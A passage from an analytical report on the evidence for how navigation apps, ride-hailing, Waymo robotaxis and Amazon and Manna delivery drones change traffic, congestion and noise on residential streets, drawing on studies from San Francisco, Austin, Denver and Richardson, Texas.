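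Without apps, many drivers would probably still have left the freeway that day, so the right comparison is the same closure with drivers finding their own way. Cabannes writes that direction signs, which followed city traffic plans, determined route choice before drivers had live traffic information. A closure in that period would have put more cars on the signed main roads and fewer on back streets. Gridlock on a particular street could have required both the sinkhole and the apps, in which case neither was the sole cause.

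Weather would also account for part of the 70% to 90% fall after the turn bans if the city made its "before" counts during that winter and its "after" counts in a calmer season. The fall is so large that weather probably doesn't explain most of it. But a turn ban stops drivers who already know the shortcut as well as those who follow an app, so even an accurate count would not show how many drivers the apps had sent.

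Local drivers had long used Mission Boulevard to avoid the freeway. City staff told Ackermann and colleagues that traffic from outside Fremont became a serious burden only when apps spread. The staff also said that drivers who relied on an app, instead of memory or habit, did not return to Mission Boulevard once the apps stopped recommending it. This is the most direct evidence against the apps in the Fremont records, but it comes from an interview without supporting figures. The longer red lights would also have discouraged drivers who never used an app.

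Similar accounts come from Los Angeles. Schade and colleagues cite a 2014 news report that traffic rose substantially on residential streets in Sherman Oaks, next to one of the country's busiest freeways, as drivers began to use Waze. The claim comes without traffic counts. Christian Gunning, a commuter from nearby Encino, told the Associated Press that finding the best shortcut was "like competitive sport" until Waze gave everyone access. By this account, the shortcuts already had some traffic, and Waze multiplied the number of people who knew about them. An estimate of the app's effect should therefore include the drivers who already used the shortcuts in the baseline.

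National traffic figures can't establish whether navigation apps are sending more drivers down residential streets. In 2020 the Guardian reported that cut-through traffic was increasing on residential streets in the UK and that experts blamed navigation apps. But traffic on minor roads can also rise because of new housing or more home deliveries, and a national total doesn't distinguish residents' cars from commuters'. The totals are also estimates based on a sample of roads, because Britain has too many minor roads to count the cars on all of them. When statisticians correct the sample, an estimated increase can shrink or grow even if drivers haven't changed their routes.

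### Driverless cars that repeat one choice

Traffic is easier to attribute to robotaxis because anyone can recognize them and one company controls them. In the autumn of 2021, Waymo cars kept driving into a dead end on 15th Avenue in San Francisco, turning around and leaving. One resident said there could be up to 50 on some days, one "every five minutes", according to CBS News' *Self-driving cars keep turning down a dead-end San Francisco street*. Another said it had gone on for six to eight weeks or more.

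Waymo denied that its cars were confused when they repeatedly entered a dead-end block of 15th Avenue in San Francisco. The city had restricted through traffic on nearby Lake Street to make room for walking and cycling, so northbound cars on the block could leave only by turning around. Crowe (2021) confirmed in *Why Waymo's cars keep hitting same SF dead-end street* that every driver who entered the block had to do this.

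This explains the U-turns but not why so many Waymo cars entered the block. A human driver who makes this mistake will probably avoid the street next time, but a fleet with the same map and routing rule will repeat the choice until someone changes one of them. Waymo may also have been sending a lot of cars through the area for testing. It was still testing in the city with safety drivers on board, and neighbors rarely saw passengers. Crowe asked what the cars were doing there and got no answer before publishing. Without one, it is impossible to say how much of the disturbance came from the routing rule and how much from the number of test drives.

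A case from Atlanta in May 2026 points more clearly to routing. Residents of Battleview Drive, a dead-end street, told WSB-TV, a local station, that empty Waymos were circling there in the early morning. One resident estimated that 50 had come between six and seven o'clock the day before. If so, the houses near the entrance had 100 passes in that hour, or one every 36 seconds on average, because each car went by once on the way in and once on the way out. Parents worried about children waiting for the school bus. When a resident blocked the way with a plastic child-safety figure, eight Waymos got stuck trying to turn around.

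Nobody published a count of the cars, and the station's crew saw only one Waymo circling, at mid-morning with a person in the driver's seat. But residents filmed groups of the cars, and Waymo did not dispute the account. The company said it had "already addressed this routing behavior", and *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (Bernabe, 2026) adds that it did so with its "fleet partner".

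The usual alternative explanations hardly apply to the Waymo cars circling in Atlanta. The cars were empty, so no passenger was suggesting a shortcut, and they weren't picking anyone up. Nor would a dead end help them avoid roadworks. Growth in the fleet may have made the problem more visible, since residents had first noticed Waymos about two months earlier and large groups only in the last few weeks. Still, if a routing change ended the circling without any cut in rides, the old routing rule caused it. That would not show whether the cars then went to wait on other streets. One resident said the circling was happening in almost every small cul-de-sac in the area.

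Parked cars can also bother people. A month later, residents of Westchester complained to ABC7 Los Angeles about parked Waymos. In December 2026, Waymo apologized after a line of its cars occupied a Miami street overnight, according to ABC News' *Fleet of Waymos line up on South Florida street overnight* (2026). In both places the harm comes from the rule for where empty cars wait. The company can change that rule without slowing any passenger's trip, as long as the cars stay close enough to the next customer.

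### Data that would separate the app's effect

For ordinary cars, a traffic count alone doesn't show why traffic increased. Suppose a residential street carried 200 cars in the evening peak hour before apps became common and now carries 700. Over the same period, traffic on a similar street nearby that is no use as a shortcut rose from 200 to 260. If general growth was the same on both streets, it accounts for 60 of the 500 extra cars, and the other 440 still need to be explained.

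Suppose the app company stops recommending the street on alternate days, and the count on those days falls to 450. The app's current recommendations account for 250 of the 440 cars. The other 190 may come from roadworks, rival apps, or drivers who know the street by now. Some of those drivers may have learned it from the app, so the app has probably caused more than 250. The on-off trial that Google Research ran in ten cities could have measured this if it had only added counters on residential streets.

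Cities can collect part of the evidence themselves. Fremont's engineers typed common commutes into Google Maps and noted the routes it recommended. A city that did this every few minutes could compare the recommendations with its traffic counts. The comparison would overstate the app's effect, though, because apps recommend side streets when the freeway is jammed, which is also when drivers leave it on their own.

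An app's effect on traffic is much easier to measure when its recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to traffic. This happened by accident in Fremont. Waze quickly stopped sending drivers through one of the new turn bans, but Google took more than three months to add it to its map, and Wirtschafter watched a driver turn illegally there in the meantime. Google's update changed the advice but not the road or the sign, so the drop in illegal turns that week would have been a good estimate of how many drivers Google Maps had been sending through the ban, provided that police enforcement had not changed at the same time.

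When Boston rebuilt Centre Street, a main road where it wanted to reduce speeding, it used Waze data to check how often the app would have sent drivers off the street before and after the work. Speeding fell by more than 75%, and trips took about a minute longer in the daytime and up to two minutes longer at peak times. Waze would have sent slightly more drivers off the street than before, but Centre Street was still the fastest route 96% of the time. The Waze data only cover the app's advice, so the city would need traffic counts on the side streets to know how many drivers followed it.

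## What traffic measurements show about ride-hailing

Ride-hailing traffic is easier to trace than traffic that follows a navigation app, because anyone who opens the Uber or Lyft app can see the cars nearby. Ride-hailing did not reduce congestion in San Francisco, where Uber began and where the measurements are most detailed, although both companies had said it would do so by replacing private cars.

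### San Francisco before and after

Uber and Lyft were reluctant to share trip records with San Francisco, so researchers collected their own. The Press Democrat's *Uber and Lyft have made San Francisco's traffic much worse, study says* describes how a team at Northeastern University wrote a program that imitated the two apps and recorded the positions of available cars every five seconds for six weeks in the fall of 2016. A car disappeared from the app when its driver accepted a ride and reappeared after the drop-off, so each gap in the record indicated a ride. Analysts counted about 170,000 rides on an average weekday. In some neighborhoods, these rides made up as much as 25% of all trips at peak hours.

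Erhardt, Roy and colleagues (2019), in *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?*, combined data on these rides with speed data from INRIX, a traffic data company. They compared 1,450 stretches of road, at up to five times of day, between six weeks in late 2010, when there was hardly any ride-hailing, and a similar period in 2016.

Over those six years, San Francisco's population grew from 805,000 to 876,000 and its jobs from 545,000 to 703,000, which would have slowed traffic anyway. The researchers therefore needed a *counterfactual*, an estimate of 2016 traffic without Uber and Lyft. They started with the city's travel model, which simulates where people go and how they get there. This version reflected 2010 travel habits and didn't include ride-hailing. They ran it with the actual population, jobs and roads of 2016 to predict the traffic that growth alone would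 have produced.

The next step was to compare this prediction with the measured speeds. Travel time doesn't rise in proportion to traffic, so the researchers converted each travel time into the number of cars that would produce it:

*V* = *C*((*T*/*T*<sub>0</sub> − 1)/*α*)<sup>1/*β*</sup>

Here *T* is the measured time, *T*<sub>0</sub> is the time on an empty road, *C* is the road's capacity, and *α* and *β* are constants, which planners commonly set to 0.15 and 4. With those values, if a road has a capacity of 1,000 cars an hour and takes 60 seconds to drive when empty, a measured time of 69 seconds implies 1,000 cars an hour, and 78 seconds implies about 1,190.

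Growth in population and jobs did not explain the change in these implied volumes, which was 78% larger than the travel model predicted. Erhardt and colleagues then added two measures of ride-hailing for each road and time of day: the number of cars passing through and the number of pickups and drop-offs. They found that every 100 ride-hailing cars replaced about 31 other cars, for a net increase of 69. If Uber and Lyft had only replaced private driving, the net increase would have been zero.

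The researchers then estimated traffic without ride-hailing by setting both ride-hailing measures to zero and converting the resulting volumes back into travel times. The table includes *vehicle hours of delay*, the total time all vehicles lost compared with free-flowing traffic.

| Average weekday | 2010 | 2016 without ride-hailing | 2016 with ride-hailing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle miles | 4.92 million | 5.28 million | 5.56 million |
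| Vehicle hours of delay | 64,863 | 79,449 | 105,377 |
| Average speed (mph) | 24.0 | 22.9 | 20.9 |

Delay rose by 62%, compared with 22% in the model without ride-hailing. The 62% figure uses modeled travel times for both years; measured times give 69%. The two 2016 scenarios differ by about 26,000 hours of delay a day, or roughly nine minutes per ride, spread over everyone on those roads.

Added congestion raises delay by a larger percentage than travel time, because delay leaves out the time a trip would take on empty roads. If a trip that takes 20 minutes on empty roads goes from 28 minutes to 30, it gets 7% longer, but its delay grows from 8 minutes to 10, or 25%. In San Francisco, ride-hailing raised total delay by about 33% and total travel time by about 15%, compared with a counterfactual without ride-hailing.

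By these figures, Uber and Lyft account for 64% of the increase in delay since 2010. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, whose staff helped write the study, had earlier put their share at 51%, according to the public radio station KQED. The gap probably comes from delay that growth and ride-hailing caused together, since an extra car adds more delay on a street already full of new commuters than it would have in 2010. The 64% figure includes all of that joint delay.

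### Tourists, delivery vans and other explanations

Uber objected that the authority's analysis ignored a "spike in tourism" and the growth of freight deliveries. The growth in tourism was too small to explain the result. Visitors made 4.5% of trips within San Francisco in 2010, and the number of visitors grew 22% by 2016, which would add about 1% to all trips. Many visitors also walk, take transit or use Uber and Lyft. Ride-hailing, by comparison, accounted for 15% of vehicle trips within the city.

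The objection about deliveries is harder to answer. The travel model adds trucks as employment grows, but it doesn't include the shift to online shopping, and Erhardt and colleagues had no data on delivery vans. They point out that congestion grew more than expected on the streets and at the hours with the most ride-hailing, so vans could explain it only if they followed the same pattern. That seems unlikely for parcels, since the relative effect of ride-hailing was largest in the evening and overnight. Restaurant deliveries by car would fit the pattern better, but the study has no data on those either.

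The travel model could also be wrong about the effect of growth, because it assumes that people with the same jobs and homes travel as they did in 2010. If new downtown workers drove more than the model predicts, traffic near their offices would slow down. Ride-hailing cars gather on the same streets, so part of that slowdown would look like an effect of Uber and Lyft.

The transportation authority, which has an interest in regulating ride-hailing, also paid for the work by Erhardt and colleagues. But the researchers published their processed data, so the companies could have tested their own explanations against it. Lyft called the authority's report "flawed" and pointed to other studies that suggested ride-hailing might reduce congestion.

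### When Uber and Lyft left Austin

In May 2016, voters in Austin, Texas, upheld a city rule that required background checks for drivers, and Uber and Lyft left two days later. Their departure made it possible to see what happened when ride-hailing suddenly shrank while the city's population, jobs and roads stayed almost the same.

Tarduno (2022), in *Essays in Environmental and Public Economics*, measured travel times on 79 stretches of major road. Sensors at traffic signals detected the Bluetooth signal of a passing phone or car and timed it to the next sensor. Because traffic often changes in early summer, Tarduno compared the change after May 9, 2016 with the change after the same date in 2015, when both companies operated all year. The comparison ends on August 1 because smaller ride-hailing companies were starting to fill the gap.

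Traffic sped up by 2.3% in the daytime, or about four seconds per mile, and by 0.9% over all hours. The daytime result is statistically weak, since chance alone would produce a change at least that large about one time in five. Tarduno also tested for a sudden jump in 2016 speeds on the day the companies left, and found a larger daytime gain of 4.5%. When Tarduno repeated this test with 134 false dates, only five showed a bigger improvement than the real one.

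These estimates could be too low if other ride-hailing services had already replaced many of the lost rides. In a survey that November, 41% of respondents had repeated an earlier Uber or Lyft trip with another ride-hailing company. If the share was already that high in the summer, removing all ride-hailing might have changed speeds by as much as 7.6%.

Uber and Lyft made only about 1.5% of vehicle trips in Austin, a tenth of their share in San Francisco. But they lowered average speed in Austin by about a quarter as much as in San Francisco, where the drop was about 9%. Tarduno estimates that the slower traffic cost other people in Austin $33 million to $52 million a year, about as much as riders gained from the service.

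But three months is too short to see how people adjust. Hall (2026), in *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation*, gives the example of a woman who sells her car because she can call a ride when she needs one, and who takes the bus on most days. If the service disappears, she may keep taking the bus for a few weeks and then buy another car. Measurements from those weeks would overstate how much traffic a permanent ban would remove. The same problem affects surveys that ask passengers how they would otherwise have made a trip. In San Francisco, though, there was no sign that many households had given up cars, as the average was 1.08 cars per household in 2010 and 1.10 in 2016.

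### Why comparisons of many cities disagree

An early study supports Lyft's side. In *An empirical analysis of on-demand ride sharing and traffic congestion*, Li, Hong and Zhang (2016) tracked 87 US urban areas over 11 years, used the different dates of Uber's arrival to estimate its effect, and found a significant decrease in congestion. But the data end in 2014, and most cities did not get UberX, the company's mainstream service, until 2013. The analysis also records only whether Uber had arrived, so a city with a few hundred rides a day counts the same as one with 100,000.

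The measured effect also depends on the size of the area studied. Suppose a tenth of a region's travel time is spent downtown, and ride-hailing makes those trips take 10% longer. If nothing else changes, travel time across the region rises by only 1%, which is easy to miss in annual averages. *How Do On-demand Ridesharing Services Affect Traffic Congestion?* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from the same research group, examined how the effect varies with a city's compactness, and its results imply more congestion in compact cities.

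Similarly, *Do Ride-Hailing Services Worsen Freeway Congestion and Air Quality?* (Krishnamurthy and Ngo, 2024) found that weekday freeway congestion in California fell in the average county after Uber arrived, but only at off-peak times. This doesn't contradict the San Francisco study, which found the largest effects downtown and on arterials, because drivers don't pick up passengers on freeways. NBER's *Ride-Hailing Services Associated with Uptick in Traffic Deaths* (2020) summarizes another multi-city study, which found that congestion and miles driven had increased where ride-hailing was common.

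Vancouver offers an unusual comparison because British Columbia kept ride-hailing out until January 2020, mainly to protect taxis. *VancUber* (Cairncross, Hall and Palsson, 2024) compares the city with a "synthetic Vancouver", a weighted average of cities that did get Uber, with weights chosen to match Vancouver's congestion before 2013. Denver made up 54% of the average and Boston 36%. Any later difference in congestion between the real and synthetic Vancouver would be the estimated effect of ride-hailing.

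Congestion in the synthetic city was between 0.2% and 12.5% higher, depending on the year, but no difference was statistically significant. Cairncross and colleagues conclude that the effect is probably small, partly because it didn't grow as ride-hailing did. Their argument is reasonable, but the 95% confidence interval for the average effect runs from −6.1% to 20.7%, so the data can't rule out a large increase.

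In a review of 56 papers on how ride-hailing affects congestion, public transit and traffic deaths, estimates of the change in travel time range from −4.5% to +29.0%, with an average close to zero. This average does not predict the effect in every city. The same service could slightly reduce traffic in a spread-out suburb, where it fills gaps in transport, and increase congestion in a dense downtown, and averaging the two would hide both effects.

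Some of the estimates also measure different things. Those for distance driven range up to +83.5%, the same figure as a well-known Denver result for the driving needed to carry ride-hailing passengers. Total traffic in Denver did not rise by nearly that much.

### Miles without a passenger

The Denver result comes from an experiment in which the researcher Alejandro Henao drove for Uber and Lyft in 2016. *Impacts of Ridesourcing on VMT, Parking Demand, Transportation Equity, and Travel Behavior* (Henao, Marshall and Janson, 2019) reports data from 416 rides and surveys of 311 passengers. Henao drove 4,951 miles, 2,930 of them with a passenger. The other 40.8% were empty, and the researchers consider this a conservative estimate.

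Every 100 miles with a passenger therefore required another 69 without one. If all the passengers would otherwise have driven themselves the same distance, ride-hailing would have increased the miles driven by 69%. But about a third told Henao they would have walked, cycled or taken transit, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Two Ways Uber and Lyft Are Clogging Denver-Area Streets* (2017). The researchers arrived at the 83.5% increase by accounting for what passengers would have done instead.

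This evidence is limited because it comes from one driver, Henao, whose habits may not have been typical. A driver who parks between rides will drive fewer empty miles than one who circles in search of the next passenger. Erhardt and colleagues cite estimates of about 50% empty driving in New York and 20% in San Francisco.

The San Francisco figure is probably too low. A car disappeared from the app as soon as its driver accepted a ride, so the researchers couldn't see the drive to the passenger and treated it as part of the ride. The average wait in the city was three minutes, long enough for a car to cover about a mile at the average traffic speed.

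### Cheap rides or the dispatch rule?

In San Francisco, ride-hailing increased driving on the measured roads by 279,000 miles a day. Each mile driven by a ride-hailing car added only 0.69 miles to the total, so these cars must have driven roughly 406,000 miles a day and replaced about 127,000 miles of other driving. If they drove 20% of their miles without passengers, as in the city as a whole, those empty miles came to about 81,000 a day, or 29% of the increase.

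Most of the other 71% comes from people using ride-hailing for trips they would not otherwise have made by car. Surveys that Erhardt and colleagues cite found that 43% to 61% of ride-hailing trips replaced walking, cycling or transit, or would not have happened at all. *Is Uber a solution to traffic congestion or a problem* (Mani, Agarwal and Telang, 2020) argues that the overall effect on congestion depends on whether riders switch from cars or from public transport. These added car trips happen only because rides are cheap and convenient, so a better route-choice policy can't remove them, but a fee could discourage some.

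The dispatch rule has more influence over empty driving, because better matching can shorten the drives to passengers, as in the earlier example from Lyft. The unmeasured drives to passengers are part of the 71%, so better dispatch might remove more traffic than we would expect from the 29%. But cars also drive around empty because there are more cars than riders need at that moment. The size of this surplus depends on how many drivers the companies attract and where the app suggests they wait. The study did not track drivers' commutes, though 70% of San Francisco's ride-hailing drivers lived outside the city.

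Stops at the curb can do more harm than the driving. Erhardt and colleagues estimate that each pickup or drop-off on a major arterial disrupts the curb lane for 145 seconds. If there are ten stops in an hour, they disrupt the lane for 1,450 seconds, or 40% of the time. For a lane that can carry 900 cars an hour, this has the same effect as adding about 360 cars to the road.

Getting in or out of a car takes only about a minute of the estimated 145 seconds. The researchers attribute the rest to the time traffic needs to recover, which is plausible on a crowded street. But places with many pickups also tend to have double-parked vans and pedestrians crossing, and if these became more common after 2010, the estimate could include some of the delay they caused.

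The number of stops depends on the number of rides, but the app can change where cars stop. On Valencia Street, where evening congestion had risen sharply, Lyft stopped picking up passengers between 16th and 19th streets and sent them to side streets. This may well have helped traffic on Valencia, but it also moved the waiting cars closer to people's homes. KQED reported the change without traffic counts, so it's unclear whether total delay fell.

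Ride-hailing cars also gather where and when extra traffic causes the most delay. In San Francisco, about a quarter of their mileage fell within the six busiest commuting hours, and they were concentrated downtown. Under the fourth-power planning formula described earlier, adding a car to a full street delays others 16 times as much as adding one to a half-full street.

Most of this clustering follows from where passengers want to go, but an operator could tell empty cars to wait outside the busiest area. Pickups would then take longer, so the rule would help only if it reduced delay downtown by more than the extra driving added. The San Francisco results don't show whether it would, because the study reported a single combined effect for empty and occupied cars.

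The study can't show whether Uber's and Lyft's choice of routes made traffic worse either. The researchers didn't know which streets drivers took with passengers, so they assigned each ride to the fastest path in the travel model. The speed data also leave out many local roads. The study compares the city with and without ride-hailing trips, not the same trips under two routing rules.

### From drivers to robotaxis

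The San Francisco, Austin and Denver measurements all come from 2016, when every ride-hailing car had a human driver. According to Hall's review, Waymo's driverless service provided 700,000 rides in 2023, more than four million in 2024, and over 250,000 a week in four cities by May 2025. That is about 36,000 rides a day, roughly a fifth of what Uber and Lyft carried in San Francisco alone in 2016. Waymo planned to operate in 17 cities by the end of 2026, so the comparison is already dated.

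How much a fleet adds to traffic depends on ride length and empty driving as well as the number of rides. If Waymo's rides were as long as Henao's in Denver, about seven miles each, 250,000 weekly rides would mean 1.75 million miles with passengers. The fleet would drive about 440,000 more miles empty if empty driving made up 20% of its total, as in San Francisco, but 1.2 million more at Denver's rate. Its total mileage would be about 35% higher at Denver's rate than at San Francisco's, for the same passengers.

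A robotaxi fleet would probably differ from ride-hailing in both cities. It doesn't need drivers to commute from the suburbs, but its cars have to travel to depots for charging and cleaning. An idle car also costs less without a driver to pay, so a company can afford to keep more of them on the street. The company decides whether they circle or park, as the cases in Atlanta and Los Angeles showed.

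Price may matter more than any of this. Hall cites an estimate that Waymo rides cost 31% to 41% more than comparable Uber or Lyft rides, which should limit the number of new trips for now. Ride-hailing made up only 0.4% of all trips by people in the United States in 2022, so it could grow a lot if driverless cars make it cheaper. A city that measured traffic before and after such a price cut would probably find more congestion, even if dispatch software had improved in the meantime.

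Robotaxis could make it easier to separate the two effects. A company that controls every car in its fleet can alternate daily between two rules for where empty cars wait while keeping fares and service areas the same, much as Google did with its routes. If passengers' waiting times and the number of rides stayed about the same, any difference in empty miles or traffic between the two sets of days would come from the change in rule.

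## What complaints and flight records show about delivery drones

The effect of a routing rule should be easier to study with delivery drones than with cars, because one company plans every flight and most flights start and end at the same depot. A Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule called Remote ID also requires drones in the United States to broadcast signals, so residents with a suitable receiver can log the flights near them. Few seem to do so, and most of the public record is complaints.

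### One neighborhood in Richardson, Texas

In June 2025, the city council of Richardson, a suburb of Dallas, voted 4–3 to let Amazon run a drone depot at one of its warehouses. Flights began in December, and within three months the depot had made more than 13,000 deliveries, or about 150 a day, to homes up to 7.5 miles away. The depot is just south of a hospital, where the FAA keeps drones out of the airspace to protect emergency helicopters. According to the Dallas Observer's *Richardson Cracks Down on Drone Delivery Following Nuisance Noise Complaints*, most of the flights passed over one neighborhood because of this no-fly zone.

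Jonathan Pace, who works from home less than a mile from the depot, bought a tracker that picks up Remote ID signals. On one January day, it recorded nearly nine drones an hour between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m., according to Inside Climate News' *Drone Delivery Could Cut Pollution. Can Communities Live With the Noise?* Some appeared to fly as low as 135 feet, although Amazon had told residents to expect at least 150. At the depot that month, a drone took off or landed every three to five minutes, or 12 to 20 times an hour. Pace's count is about 45% to 75% of that traffic, which roughly fits the claim that most flights crossed one neighborhood. However, his record covers only one day, and a tracker can also pick up drones that pass nearby without flying over the owner's house.

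Pace told the Dallas Observer, for *North Texas is Embracing Drone Delivery, But It Can Be Pretty Annoying*, that each drone was audible for four or five seconds. Nine drones an hour make less than a minute of noise in total, but one passes about every seven minutes. Richardson's mayor, Amir Omar, also thought repetition was the main problem. *Council Recap* (Steger, 2026), a local blogger's critical account of a March 9 council meeting, quotes Omar telling Amazon that hearing three drones during a round of golf is very different from hearing 15 or 20.

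### How a no-fly zone makes a corridor

Suppose the no-fly zone around the hospital is a circle with a radius of half a mile, centered one mile north of the depot, and customers live in every direction. From the depot, the circle blocks 30 degrees on each side of due north, because its radius is half the distance to its center (sin 30° = 1/2). About a sixth of the customers live behind it. The shortest permitted route to any of them is a straight line that just touches the circle, then a curve along its edge, then another straight line to the house. Drones bound for these addresses therefore leave the depot along the same two lines, one on each side of the hospital.

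At 150 deliveries a day, drones fly each of these lines about 25 times a day, counting flights out and back. Without the zone, about seven drones a day would pass within 200 feet to either side of a house half a mile from the depot, compared with about 29 now for a house under one of the lines.

This corridor depends on the depot and the routing rule as well as the no-fly zone. With a second depot on the far side of the hospital, drones would reach some of those customers from another direction. If the routing rule allowed slightly longer routes, the software could send drones past the zone at different distances from its edge.

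In Richardson, the flights are probably even more concentrated than in this example. Amazon's representative told the council that the depot had "only three paths and one divert path". If the drones used the three paths equally and returned along the path they took out, they would fly along each path 100 times a day.

Adding paths would spread the noise, but it might also bring more flights. The FAA's approval allows up to 1,000 deliveries a day, and the representative said the small number of paths was one reason the depot couldn't reach even half of that. At 150 deliveries a day, going from three paths to nine would cut the daily passes on each from 100 to about 33. If deliveries then tripled to 450 a day, each path would be back at 100 passes, and three times as many neighborhoods would be under a flight path.

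### What the city asked for and what it got

At the March meeting, the city asked Amazon to provide a new noise survey, strengthen privacy protections and consider other routes. Omar suggested limiting flights to between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m., instead of the current 7 a.m. to 10 p.m.

In February, Amazon had already raised the minimum altitude of outbound flights to an average of 225 feet and sent some of them east over a commercial area first (Zeff, 2026, *Amazon rolls out drone delivery changes after resident concerns*). It also agreed to stop flying over a church next to the depot (Magill, 2026, *Amazon Prime Air Adjusts Course After Richardson Setbacks*). Amazon's Sam Bailey said quieter hardware was not coming soon, so altitude was the main way to reduce noise. But going from 200 to 225 feet makes a drone directly overhead only about one decibel quieter, if sound spreads evenly in all directions.

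The eastward route gives drones time to climb before they reach homes, but then takes them over another neighborhood, Creek Hollow Estates. Pace said things improved after Amazon moved flights away, although the tracker still showed some below the promised altitude. Amazon blamed downdrafts, an explanation Pace didn't believe. In May, a reader who lives under a flight path commented below Magill's article that six to eight drones an hour were still passing 50 to 100 feet above the roof. The two residents may live under different paths, and Amazon's flight logs could show which residents the route change helped and which it harmed.

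According to Steger, Amazon's representative gave several reasons for not rerouting more flights: FAA safety concerns about flying over highways, the loss of efficiency, and the difficulty of programming drones to follow main roads. The loss of efficiency depends on the length of the trip. If a customer lives three miles away and the drone first flies half a mile at right angles to the direct line, the trip gets 0.54 miles, or 18%, longer. At the drone's top speed of 73 mph, that adds 27 seconds, which hardly matters to the customer. On a 7.5-mile trip, the same detour would add only about 7% to the distance, but a drone already near the limit of its range might not have enough battery for it.

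City Manager Don Magner told Magill in the spring that feedback had generally been positive since the changes, but that people under the flight path still wanted higher altitudes and more varied routes. The council decided not to rezone the depot because of the legal risks (Zeff, 2026, *Amazon drone facility will not be rezoned*). Residents near the depot complained of a "drone highway" overhead (UAS Vision, *Texas Residents Complain About Amazon Prime Air ‘Drone Highway’ Overhead*). The dispute was still going on in late September (Rowe, 2026, *Richardson residents protest loud, low-flying Amazon delivery drones*).

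### College Station

Amazon had already left another Texas city, College Station, after a dispute about noise. In 2024 it asked the FAA to let it increase flights at its depot there from 200 a day to 469. According to The Drone Girl's *New details emerge on planned Arizona Amazon drone delivery service*, yearly flights would have risen from about 52,000 to 171,329. The delivery area would have grown from 43.7 to 174 square miles, and flights would have continued after dark, until 10 p.m.

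Flights per square mile would have fallen by 17%, from about 1,190 a year to 985, because the area was going to grow faster than the number of flights. But that average doesn't reflect the increase around the depot. Every flight still had to leave from and return to the same place, so the homes nearby would have had 3.3 times as many flights as before.

In a letter published by the City of College Station, Mayor John Nichols told the FAA that the city was excited to have Amazon but did "not support their request in its entirety". *Amazon's delivery drones are too loud for the residents* (Confino, 2024) reports that the city manager had measured the drones at 47 to 61 decibels but called these tests "anecdotal". An Amazon executive then told residents that the company would not renew its lease.

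Amazon cut the number of flights that summer and switched to quieter drones in November. In January 2025 it grounded its drones nationwide for a software update, according to UAS Vision's *Noise Complaints Ground Amazon’s Delivery Drones in Texas*. It later ended the service in College Station, as Flying reported in *Amazon Ends Drone Delivery in Texas City*. The College Station case therefore doesn't show whether quieter drones alone would have satisfied the neighbors, because Amazon introduced those drones after it had reduced flights and only about two months before it stopped flying. Amazon also didn't try spreading the same number of deliveries over more paths.

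### What a complaint count measures

The Irish Times gives complaint figures for Manna, a company that delivers takeaways and coffee by drone in the Blanchardstown area of Dublin. Tisch's *Drones Bring Packages, Plus Noise and Privacy Concerns in Michigan* gives complaint figures for two cities near Detroit, where Amazon began flying drones in November 2025.

| Place | Who received the complaints | Complaints | Deliveries |
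|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin | Fingal County Council, in about a year | 25, of which 18 mainly about noise | Not given for that year |
| Dublin | Manna, since launch | Just under 80 | 170,000 |
| Ferndale, Michigan | City | About 5 | Not disclosed |
| Hazel Park, Michigan | City | Fewer than 12 | Not disclosed |
| Richardson, first weeks | Amazon | None | Not given |

A complaint count is the number of people the drones bother, multiplied by the share of them who complain and the average number of complaints each complainant makes. Only the total is known, so Fingal's 25 complaints could represent a few people or thousands, though neither extreme is likely. They would represent 2,500 people if one bothered resident in 100 complained once, and five people if everyone bothered complained five times.

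Amazon's count of zero complaints came from the first few weeks of the Richardson service. In the same article, Pace described hearing nine drones in an hour. Bailey later told the council that the first complaint came from a church on December 16 and that neighborhood representatives complained a month later. People may need time to decide that a noise is permanent and to find out whom to tell.

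Detroit-area residents have difficulty finding out where to complain about drones. Ferndale says on its website that it has no power over the flights and refers residents to Amazon and the FAA. When Lauren Guastella, a Ferndale resident, contacted the FAA, it replied that nuisance and privacy were matters for state or local authorities. Some people will give up after the first referral, and others will be counted three times because they complain to the city, Amazon and the FAA. In Dublin, some complaints may be counted in both the council's 25 and the company's 80, and neither figure includes complaints made to councillors. One councillor said that only housing and school places had come up more often than drones.

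Amazon told Tisch that fewer than 1% of customer service inquiries about its drones concerned noise. If customers asked twice as many questions about their orders, that share would fall by nearly half, even with no change in the noise or the number of complaints about it. Residents who never order anything are also less likely to contact customer service.

Dividing complaints by deliveries makes places of different sizes easier to compare. Manna received about one complaint for every 2,100 deliveries. At that rate, Richardson's first 13,000 deliveries would have produced about six complaints. But at the March council meeting alone, 12 people handed in comment cards opposing the drones and eight signed up to speak (Steger, 2026, *"Some Concerns" about Drones*). Opposition may be stronger in Richardson, or a public meeting may draw out people who would never write to a company.

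Complaints per delivery also tend to fall as a service grows. If 80 people complain in the first year, get no result and don't complain again, the rate halves once total deliveries have doubled, even though the noise has got worse.

To detect the effect of concentrated routes, a city would also need to know how many people the drones fly over. Suppose 150 drones a day pass over one neighborhood of 500 people, and 10% of the residents complain. The operator then spreads the flights evenly over ten such neighborhoods, and 1% of the residents complain. The total stays at 50 complaints, but the lower rate suggests that the drones bother each resident much less. The best record would combine the number of passes over each home with the number of different households that complain.

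Delivery totals have the opposite bias. Magner told Magill that more than 15,000 deliveries showed that residents largely supported the service. The deliveries show that people want the packages, but customers can live anywhere within 7.5 miles of the depot, an area of about 177 square miles, while noise is most frequent near it. Many of the people who benefit live elsewhere, as with drivers who take a shortcut.

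### Objections that new routes would not answer

Noise was the main subject of 18 of the 25 complaints in Fingal. Other people worried about cameras or crashes. Changing the routes affects each concern differently.

Spreading flights over more paths reduces how often each household hears a drone, but it means that drones with cameras fly over more households. Amazon says its cameras are for navigation and safe delivery and nobody watches the footage live. Manna says its camera switches on only when the drone hovers 14 metres above the delivery point, and records nothing. Residents who don't believe these assurances may be bothered almost as much by one flight a day as by ten.

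Spreading flights also changes who is at risk from a crash but doesn't make crashes less common. On February 4, 2026, an Amazon drone hit an apartment building in Richardson and fell near a sidewalk. It had just made a delivery in a small open area, and Bailey said the building's size had interfered with its GPS. Amazon stopped delivering to larger apartment buildings in the city. Tisch mentions another Amazon drone that crashed into a garden in Darlington, England, while making a delivery. Both accidents happened at the customer's end of the trip, so a different route from the depot would probably not have prevented them.

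Some people in Dublin objected to the purpose of the flights. One resident told The Irish Times that drones might be acceptable for blood transfusions or medicine, but not for takeaways. Quieter drones or more spread-out flights would not address that objection. However, Manna says it is also running trials with defibrillators.

### The benefits

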